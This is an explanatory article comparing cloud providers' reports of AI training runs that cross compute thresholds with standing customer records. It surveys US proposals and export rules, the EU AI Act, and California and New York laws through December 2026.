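# Reporting AI training runs that cross a compute threshold, compared with keeping standing records on all cloud customers

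## What are threshold reports and standing customer records?

Threshold reports and standing customer records are two ways for a government to learn from cloud companies who is training very large AI models. A threshold report is a notice that a cloud company files only when a customer's computing passes a set amount. Standing customer records are identity and account records that the company keeps on every customer in some class, large or small, in case officials need them later. People often discuss both under the banking phrase "know your customer", although they differ considerably in which customers they affect and what information the government receives.

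### Training compute and the companies that rent it out

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by running it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each one is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second, not the total for a training run.

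Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes around 10^26 FLOP. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculated that if everyone on Earth performed one of these operations every second, the training would take about 400 million years. The research institute Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited New York Times figures showing that OpenAI used 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10^19) to train GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10^27 to train GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

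No single chip can perform 10^26 operations in a useful time. The Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, the figure Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses as its reference. At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years. Ten thousand would need two months, and much longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older chips over 90 to 100 days. It also cites an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines large-scale AI development as thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

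*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI developers often rent their computing from a compute provider, usually a cloud company, because hardware on this scale has a high upfront cost and large operators run it more cheaply than small ones. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had access to computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic to about 1.2 million.

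When developers rent computing, the government can get information about them from their cloud providers. Five companies held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a duty on providers would fall on few firms and still reach a great many developers. But a rule that covered only sales to outsiders would miss most of the work of Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI, which mainly use chips that their parent companies own. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by treating a company's supply of computing to its own AI lab like a sale.

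### Thresholds and identity checks

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. The usual candidates are 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but only two of its numerical estimates exceeded 10^26.

Lawmakers can apply the threshold to a single training run or to all the compute a customer uses over some period. A provider can measure the customer's total more easily, and Heim and colleagues point out that no single run can be larger than that total. But a threshold on total use can cause false alarms, because a company that serves a chatbot to millions of people may cross it without training anything.

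Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are before or while it serves them. Banks have had to follow such rules for decades to combat money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what US law requires of banks: verify customers' identities, find out who ultimately owns corporate customers, assess the risk each customer poses, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity.

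A customer identification program, or CIP, is the written procedure by which a bank or cloud company collects and verifies its customers' identities. A CIP can exist without a duty to report large training runs, and that duty can exist without a CIP for other customers, but American drafting has tended to join them. The rule that the Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 puts both requirements under one heading. Lawfare described the purpose of the know-your-customer (KYC) rules as showing who is training the most powerful AI systems. That is a fair description of a threshold report, but an odd one for a program that would also identify customers who don't train AI models.

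### The two designs in pure form

*White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* (Matsakis, 2023) is an early public account of the threshold report. The White House was then considering an order requiring cloud companies to disclose any customer that bought more than a certain amount of computing, much as American banks report cash transactions above $10,000. The companies would not have to disclose customers that bought less. The order would give American authorities early warning if, for example, a company in the Middle East began to build a powerful language model on Amazon's cloud.

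*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something close to pure standing records. Under its know-your-customer (KYC) proposal, large cloud providers would log all access and usage, however ordinary, tie each entry to a verified identity, and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone unverified.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a cloud provider has two customers. A drug company rents 64 H100 chips for a month to model proteins. Even at full rated speed, these chips would perform about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly one three-hundredth of the threshold. An AI developer rents 50,000 of the same chips for four months and runs them at a third of their rated speed, so it reaches the threshold after about five weeks. Under pure threshold reporting, officials then receive the AI developer's name but learn nothing about the drug company. Under pure standing records,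 the provider identifies both customers at the outset and logs what each of them uses, but officials don't learn about either customer until they ask.

Threshold reports cover fewer people than standing customer records but give the government more information about the people they cover. Standing records are therefore not simply a more extensive version of threshold reports.

### Records with the provider, records with the government

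Customer records can be held in a government database, or they can stay with the cloud provider and reach the government only through a demand, an inspection or a report. The debate often merges these two arrangements, but whether officials have to ask for the records depends on who holds them. Matsakis noted the worry that the White House plan could amount to a surveillance program. As described, that plan called for threshold reports, and most customers would never have appeared in them.

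Heim and colleagues distinguish standing records from threshold reports. They argue that in many cases providers should keep information internally and release it only under existing legal powers, for example in response to a warrant. When a customer undertakes a large training run, however, regulators may want to require a report without waiting for suspicion. They also suggest that regulators should be able to see broad figures on computing use on request, while the detailed records stay confidential unless an investigation or a court case requires them.

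Where a record is kept changes what an official must do to read it. An official can search a government database by typing in a name, but to get a record held by a provider, the official has to pick a provider, describe the customer or conduct of interest, and cite some authority for the demand, which the provider can contest. However, a search is faster than a demand, and a provider may have deleted the record or may have its own reasons to be unhelpful. Cloud companies often have conflicts of interest with their customers, as Matsakis observed of Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI that also rents computing to OpenAI's potential rivals. Leaving records with providers also offers little protection if the law lets officials demand everything, every month, without giving a reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* comes close to this when it suggests adding chips that automatically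 log large-scale use and send the data to an oversight body.

Any scheme of this kind can be defined by whom the record covers, who holds it, and what triggers its disclosure to government.

| Scheme | Whom does the record cover? | Who holds it? | What makes it move to government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure threshold report | Customers that cross the threshold | Government, once the provider files | The crossing |
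| Standing records with the provider | Every customer in the class | The provider | A legal demand or an inspection |
| Standing records with government | Every customer in the class | Government | Routine transfer, with no event needed |
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Customers near or above the threshold | The provider | A match with a "high-risk" profile |

The last row combines the two types. Egan and Heim use the threshold to decide which customers the provider must identify, and a separate test to decide which it must report. Their suggested signs of high risk include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. The provider would keep records on a large American developer that showed none of these signs, but might never report it to the government.

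### The case for each

The great advantage of threshold reports is that they leave ordinary customers alone. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* imply that the five leading developers together used roughly 35 to 45 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Everyone else used the rest, for recommendation systems, research, and the many businesses that rent a few chips at a time. Those five developers must make up a far smaller share of customers than of computing. The few customers that do cross the threshold can afford to file reports. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, which is now a small model by frontier standards. A government that collects only these reports also holds less data that could be leaked or misused.

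Standing records let officials answer questions that nobody anticipated. A threshold depends on a guess about which activity will matter, and the guess may be wrong. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher whom Matsakis interviewed, objected that facial recognition and other tools with a record of harmful use need far less computing than language models and would probably never trigger a report. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also recommends monitoring use below the threshold, because a foreign adversary might split a large job into pieces that each stay under the line, or send its small jobs abroad to free its own chips for training.

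Standing records can also help investigators work out who was responsible for an accident or an attack. Heim and colleagues count this attribution among the main purposes of record keeping, and they think it is most valuable when the developer has broken the law and kept poor records of its own. A provider can't log a run after it has ended, so if investigators trace a harmful model to a run of 10^24 FLOP, they can find the customer only if the provider kept the account details and usage logs.

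Providers can log who rented which chips and for how long, but they generally cannot see a customer's code or data. Even complete standing records would therefore not show what a model learned or what its maker meant to do with it.

The choice between the two designs is complicated because a government cannot have threshold reports in their pure form: providers must track customers' use before it crosses the threshold. In the invented case, the provider can report the AI developer in the fifth week only if it has been counting since the first. Sometimes a contract states the total in advance, but customers also buy more as they go, and Egan and Heim conclude that providers should monitor use continuously to catch those approaching the threshold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which the provider gathers allocation logs and billing records,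 links them to each customer's identifier and adds up the operations. Because this is relatively invasive, the paper suggests confining it to customers above a certain level of use, whom a provider can identify only if it already measures use in some rougher way.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that compute thresholds and reporting duties cannot be verified or enforced without the visibility that standing customer records give, and that even with them, one provider's records do not show what the same customer is running at another. Providers already keep much of the necessary information for billing. But keeping standing records means that the drug company with its 64 chips is in the provider's files too, although the main appeal of a threshold rule was that it would leave such customers alone.

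## Which design have governments chosen?

Governments have mostly chosen neither design so far. The United States proposed both together in January 2024 but has put neither into force. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws with compute thresholds, but those laws place duties on the companies that develop AI models, not on cloud companies that only rent out the chips. The American rule that most affects data centers today is an export rule of November 2026. It requires a license when a data center supplies a large amount of computing to Chinese companies, but it does not require routine reports of training runs.

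### The cloud proposal of January 2024

On January 29, 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed regulations for every American seller of "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software of their own choosing. The proposal covered free trials and virtual private servers, the portions of a machine that people rent for a few dollars a month to host a website. A small hosting firm with no AI chips would have needed a customer identification program (CIP), just as Amazon would.

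The CIP applied to foreign customers. Before opening an account, a provider had to work out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners (anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 percent of it) were US persons. If they all were, the rest of the regulations did not apply. Otherwise the provider had to collect the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number, the means and source of payment (including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet), and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, with the date and time of each access. It then had to verify the customer's identity, through documents or another method, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

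This is narrower than keeping standing records on everyone, but by less than it seems, because a provider cannot separate foreigners from Americans without asking both. The draft also required "reasonable due diligence" on customers who claimed to be American. The drug company with 64 chips from the earlier example would have had to show who owned it even if it were based in Boston, and a Swiss investor with a 25 percent stake would have brought it into the full program.

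The provider would have kept the records. Each year it would have certified to Commerce that its program met the standard, described its methods, and reported some totals, such as how many customers it had and how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify. The draft required the certificate to name the provider's foreign resellers but not its customers. Officials who wanted a customer's details would have had to ask for them, and the draft gave "law enforcement requests for such records" as one reason for keeping them. It also required foreign resellers to run equivalent programs and American providers to cut off any reseller that refused.

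Alongside the CIP, the draft contained an unusual kind of threshold report, triggered by what the provider knew. A provider had to file with Commerce within 15 days whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a law firm's guide to the draft, explains that knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability, and that officials can infer it if the provider deliberately avoided finding out. A provider could gain this knowledge from a count of operations, a contract or a conversation with the customer.

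Commerce illustrated the duty with four cases. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the recipient will spend the credits on training such a model. The investor has to report even if training hasn't started. In the third, a model looks too small at first but turns out to qualify during training, and the transaction then becomes reportable. In the fourth, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a building that someone else owns. The company training the model has to file the report, rather than the building's owner.

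The report would have repeated the customer's identity details and added facts about the run: the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protects the finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It would also have listed the customer's security breaches over the previous four years. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the penalty over a contract to train a frontier model could be very large. A provider with a good program against abuse could get an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

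The draft proposed threshold-based reporting but did not set the threshold. Commerce left the technical conditions for a "large" model to interpretive rules that it would publish later. The executive order behind the reports set an interim threshold, which covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

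Each of the draft's two designs comes from a different executive order. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, directed Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. It targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack and vanish before anyone can identify them, and it had little to do with AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a general order on AI from October 2023, added the reports on large training runs.

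On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the threshold reports, but left in place Executive Order 13984, the basis for the standing records. Someone worried about surveillance of ordinary customers would have wanted the reverse. Commerce could probably still finish the Customer Identification Program on its own, but the training reports would need a new order or some other legal basis.

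Gibson Dunn thought in February 2024 that the Department of Commerce would likely finalize its draft rule within months. In March 2025, the AGORA database of AI laws still listed the draft as proposed and not enacted, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal is formally pending but seems dormant.

### Reports from developers and cluster owners

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a second set of reports, this time from the developers themselves. Any US person training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months, would have had to notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls. So would anyone who had or planned to acquire a computing cluster with very fast internal networking and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips at their rated 8-bit speed. The notices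 would have been quarterly, and the bureau would have followed up with questions about security, ownership of the model weights and the results of safety tests. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would meet either condition.

A large cloud company would also have had to file under this proposal, but as the owner of a cluster. The filing would have described its machines and not its customers.

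The two 2024 proposals complement each other. The September draft put the duty on American developers directly, because the government can order them to report. The January draft covered foreign developers through their American cloud providers, because a developer in Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen may ignore an American order but the company it rents from cannot.

The September proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defense, but Executive Order 14110 was what required Commerce to use the law this way. Trump revoked the order before Commerce issued a final rule, and the proposal effectively lapsed, though not formally.

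### Laws that bind developers

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known compute threshold in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that its model does not pose systemic risk. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, protect the weights, and keep technical documentation that includes the amount of computation used. The Act calls the developer a "provider", but a *compute* provider has no duty to notify anyone. These obligations began on August 2, 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them.

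The notification is close to a threshold report in everything except who files it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It uses the higher figure of 10^26 operations, but only to decide which companies it covers. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it does not have to tell the state that a training run has taken place. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If a company trained a very large model and never released it, the state might learn of the model only through those summaries or after an accident.

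Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. Like that law, it combines the 10^26 threshold with the $500 million revenue test. It requires a published safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. These requirements are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody has had to file anything under the act.

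Placing the reporting duty on developers has advantages. Only the developer knows what it is training, on what data, and how large it plans the run to be. It can also add up the computing it uses across several cloud providers and its own data center. And if officials want the developer to act, such as by testing a model for dangerous abilities or guarding the weights, it is pointless to send the order to the data center's owner.

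A cloud company can provide a second account of a training run, separate from the developer's. When a developer files late, understates its total or never files, the European Commission has no independent report to check against. It has to rely on press coverage, leaks and outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. Those may be enough for OpenAI or Google, whose large models are well known, but they are a much weaker way to find an obscure developer, or one abroad that doesn't want to sell its model in Europe. Duties on developers therefore help governments supervise companies they already know about, but duties on cloud providers are better for discovering others. The 2023 White House plan that Matsakis described was meant to discover unknown developers, but no law now in force requires routine reports for that purpose.

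### California's vetoed duty on cluster operators

California nearly enacted a law with both kinds of duty. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have placed safety requirements on developers. It also contained a section on operators of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

Under that section, the operator needed written procedures for any customer who used enough computing to train a "covered model", broadly one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator had to obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to repeat the assessment each time the customer came back for a similar amount of computing. It also had to log the customer's access, keep its records for seven years, give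 them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

The section did not require operators to report to the state automatically. The threshold determined whose records the operator kept, and the operator handed them over only on demand. Egan and Heim's proposal is similar, except that it would add reports on high-risk customers. The federal draft of the same year covered foreign customers of any size, even a student renting a web server, and largely ignored Americans. SB 1047 made no distinction of nationality and would have required no records on the drug company with its 64 chips.

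Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He said he objected to using size as a measure of danger, because a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized ones did harm. That is an argument against compute thresholds in general, and it has little bearing on whether cluster operators should know their customers. Yet SB 53, which the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced the next year, kept the threshold and dropped the duties on cluster operators.

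### The export rule of November 2026

In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised that supplying computing power over a grid or cloud was not subject to export controls, and it repeated this advice in 2014, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip in Malaysia.

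*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, largely closes that route. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the export regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm is therefore covered. The bureau reviews applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, need no license.

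Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of chip speed. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100, that is about 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

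This is a small amount by the standards of frontier AI. The cluster threshold in SB 1047 and the September 2024 proposal was more than 60 times higher. At a third of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need over six years to perform 10^26 operations, although they could pass the European threshold of 10^25 in less than eight months. Comparisons with training thresholds are limited, however, because those thresholds count operations a customer has performed, while the November rule counts capacity. A data center can therefore cross the November threshold on the day it hands the machines over to a customer, whether the customer trains a model, runs a chatbot or leaves the chips idle.

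An operator cannot easily avoid the threshold by dividing work between buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating computing for Chinese customers from the rest, and that industry comment on the threshold and the method of aggregation in particular. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, although the rule already applies.

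The license requirement still applies after a chip is sold. If an operator in Thailand buys 5,000 chips for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, the change of use counts as a transfer that needs a license, even though the original exporter may have done nothing wrong. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the license. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

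The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China and the other listed countries. This indirectly produces something like standing customer records. To find which customers have a Chinese parent, an operator must look into the ownership of its customers generally, and to show that it stayed below 12,000,000 TPP, it must track how much capacity each Chinese-owned customer has. A prudent operator will keep those findings on file in case the bureau investigates.

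The government receives much less information. An operator that wants to serve a large Chinese customer must apply for a license, so officials learn about that customer before the service begins or continues. An operator that turns the customer away or limits it to 500 chips does not have to apply. An American or French developer can rent 50,000 chips in a foreign data center for a record-breaking training run without anyone needing a license under this part of the rule. The rule also controls only exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, a case that the January 2024 proposal would have covered.

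The rule includes one routine report, which covers chip shipments. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt on condition of reporting, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that the reports are monthly. The reports are a condition for shipping chips without a license and do not depend on anyone's training run.

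The rule's purpose explains much of this. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. To do that, officials need to block certain customers, and any general picture they gained of who is training large models would be a by-product.

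### Customer lists in the chip rule of January 2026

An earlier export rule comes closer to giving the government customer records, though for a very small group. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling chips about as powerful as the Nvidia H200 to buyers in China and Macau. It used to presume it would deny export applications for these chips. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets the conditions listed in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

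Several requirements concern people who would use the chips remotely. The exporter must send the bureau a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which must keep out military and intelligence users, among others. The exporter must also give the bureau a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license, unless the bureau agrees.

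This list has no compute threshold, so it includes a remote user who plans to rent eight chips as well as one who plans to rent eight thousand. It is a standing record that goes to the government in advance, without any event or suspicion to prompt it. But it covers only customers of Chinese buyers that obtain these particular chips under license, and the bureau expected the change to bring in only about 100 additional applications a year. The list is also a forecast, drawn up before the chips leave the United States, so officials would need other information to find out who actually used them.

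### The Remote Access Security Act

Both export rules regulate cloud computing through the physical chip because the statute behind them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives the bureau authority over exports, reexports and transfers of items, and logging in to a computer from abroad is not obviously any of those. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the list. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives approved the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and that it would let the bureau issue licenses and impose penalties for remote access directly.

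According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), officials could use this power only after determining that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. The bill matters because it would let Commerce write identification and reporting rules for cloud services directly, instead of attaching conditions to chip sales. Those rules could presumably cover foreign customers of data centers in the United States. The bill does not by itself require cloud companies to identify anyone or report anything.

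After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It had not become law by late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it and its Senate companion in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and there is no sign that it has become law since. Meanwhile, the November rule already does part of what the bill would do, at least for data centers abroad.

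The table lists all these measures. The January 2024 proposal has two rows because its two parts had different triggers and now differ in legal status.

| Measure | Who has the duty? | What sets it off? | What must they keep or send? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal, January 2024: identity checks | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | A foreign person seeks an account | Keep identity, ownership, payment and access records; send a yearly certificate without customers' names | No final rule; Executive Order 13984 remains |
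| US cloud proposal, January 2024: training reports | US cloud companies, also for their foreign resellers | "Knowledge" of a foreign person's transaction that could train a large model | Send the customer's identity and details of the run | No final rule; Executive Order 14110 gone since January 2025 |
| US reporting proposal, September 2024 | US developers and cluster owners | A run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, current or planned | Send quarterly notices and answers to follow-up questions | No final rule; Executive Order 14110 gone since January 2025 |
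| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; keep technical documentation | In force; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers | Training above 10^26 operations brings a developer under the law; releases and incidents trigger reports | Publish transparency reports; send incident reports; the largest also send risk summaries | In force since January 2026 |
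| New York RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Training above 10^26 operations brings a developer under the law; incidents trigger reports | Publish a safety framework; send incident reports | Signed; duties due to begin January 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | Operators of large clusters (and, separately, developers) | A customer uses enough computing to train a covered model | Keep identity, purpose and access records for seven years; send them on request | Vetoed in September 2024 |
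| US chip rule, January 2026 | Exporters, with information from Chinese buyers | An application to sell H200-class chips to China or Macau | Send the buyer's screening procedures and a list of intended remote users from eight places | In force since January 15, 2026 |
| US remote access rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters and overseas data centers | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for companies from China and other listed countries | Check customers' ownership; apply for a license | In force since November 19, 2026; open for comment |
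| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody directly; Commerce would gain the power to impose duties | A finding of serious risk to national security or foreign policy | Whatever Commerce then required | Passed the House; apparently not law |

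## What does government learn under each design?

Threshold reports give the government detailed information about the few customers that cross the threshold and none about anyone else. Standing records let officials look up almost any customer, but may not help them find a large training run, because records that identify customers need not include how much computing each one uses.

A hypothetical cloud provider has 200,000 business customers with one account each. Forty of them can rent enough chips for a very large training run, and three of those forty cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a given year. The other 199,960 host websites, process payrolls or rent a few dozen chips at a time.

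### What an official holds after twelve months

Under threshold reporting, the official has three reports by the end of the year. Each names a customer and its owners and gives the size and dates of one training run. The official learns nothing about the other 37 large customers, even if one of them stopped a run at 90% of the threshold.

If the provider keeps standing records, the official may not have any customer's name. The provider has 200,000 files, and the official gets one only by asking for it. If investigators send 60 demands during the year, each about a single account, the government gets 60 files. The yearly certificate in the January 2024 proposal would not have added any names.

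If the government holds the database, the official can open all 200,000 customer files but can't tell which three customers have very large runs unless the provider also sends usage figures.

The paperwork differs just as much. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the official notice of the January 2024 proposal, estimates that an employee needs 20 minutes to identify, verify and record one customer, at a cost of about $39, and 20 minutes to report a training run. At those rates, the invented provider would spend one hour a year on its three reports. Creating 200,000 customer files would take almost 67,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 33 people, and cost $7.8 million. The actual proposal would have cost such a provider less, because it required providers to verify only foreign customers. The comparison also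 understates the work of threshold reporting, because it leaves out detecting when a customer has crossed the threshold.

### The customer file and the training-run report

The Department of Commerce listed in its January 2024 draft what each of the two documents had to contain.

| Information | Customer file | Training-run report |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name and other business names | Yes | Yes |
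| Address and place of incorporation | Yes, and where the customer will use the service | Yes, and where the training request comes from |
| Owners | Beneficial owners | Beneficial owners, including the ultimate one |
| Card, account or cryptocurrency wallet used to pay | Yes | Yes |
| Email address and telephone number | Yes | Yes |
| Internet addresses, with the time of each access | Yes | Yes |
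| Identity documents or other checks, and any discrepancies | Yes | No |
| Estimated number of operations | No | Yes |
| Expected start and finish dates | No | Yes |
| Training practices, including the model of chip | No | Yes |
| Protection of model weights, and security breaches in the past four years | No | Yes |
| Number of chips rented, and for how many hours | No | No |
| Purpose of the work | No | No |

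The customer file contains nothing about computing except when and from where the customer logged in, so an official could read all 200,000 files without finding the three large runs.

Neither document had to include the number of chips or hours. This is odd, because Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect these figures for billing and that customers can hardly alter them, whereas customers can falsify much of the information about who they are. Commerce could have asked for the billing figures after receiving a report, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer. The provider could also have used them to estimate the number of operations. But it would have had to rely on the customer for accurate information about past security breaches and the protection of the weights.

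Egan and Heim suggest collecting much more information about each customer than Commerce did. Their records might include a company's directors and board members, and the date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of each owner. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. The difference in length suits the number of customers each list would cover, since Egan and Heim would question something like the forty large customers, while Commerce would have questioned any foreigner who wanted to rent a server.

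### Five questions

The next table shows what an official could learn about the same five questions under each design, and its last row gives the burden on uninvolved customers. Standing records are assumed to include usage logs as well as the identity details in the 2024 draft. Without those logs, an official could still trace the account behind a cyberattack and see whether a company logged in last March, but could not answer the other questions. The 15-day figure comes from the 2024 draft; the other times are rough guesses.

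| Question | Threshold reports | Provider-held records | Government-held database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is training above the threshold now? | Yes, within about 15 days of a crossing | Yes, in days or weeks, if officials may ask about customers they cannot name | Yes, in minutes, as of the last update |
| Who is close to it? | No | Yes, in days or weeks, on the same condition | Yes, in minutes |
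| Did a named company rent chips last March? | Only if it crossed the threshold around then | Yes, in days, if officials ask the right provider | Yes, in minutes |
| Who owned the account later linked to a cyberattack? | Almost never | Yes, in days, if the provider still has the record | Yes, in minutes |
| Which foreign groups are expanding their use? | Only those that cross repeatedly | Yes, in weeks, if officials combine several providers' answers | Yes, in hours, if someone has linked each group's accounts |
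| Uninvolved customers on file with the government after a year | None | A few, through mistaken or broad demands | Nearly 200,000 |

Threshold reports work best for finding out who is training above the threshold, because the government receives them without having to ask. With provider-held records, an official must ask which customers have used more than a certain amount of compute. That is an unusual demand, since investigators normally ask about a person or account they already suspect. A law that let officials ask every provider this broader question every month would in effect create threshold reports.

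Threshold reports don't cover customers just below the threshold unless the government sets a second, lower one. A less intrusive option is to give regulators only the broad, anonymous usage figures that Heim and colleagues recommend. The invented provider might report that six customers used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP last quarter. An official would then know that more very large runs were likely, and could ask for names only if there was a reason to. But the provider has only forty large customers, so anyone who follows the industry could probably guess some of the six.

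To find out whether a company rented chips last March, an official first has to work out which cloud provider to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its draft rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, a wide range because it did not know how many telecommunications resellers also resold cloud services. An official who did not know which provider the company used might have to write to all of them. With a single database, the official would need only one search, but it would miss the rental if the company had used a subsidiary and nobody had recorded the connection.

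Trump's Executive Order 13984 called for standing records to help trace the accounts behind cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that some hackers rent from foreign resellers who may not record their customers' identities. If they don't, a court order to the reseller may produce nothing useful.

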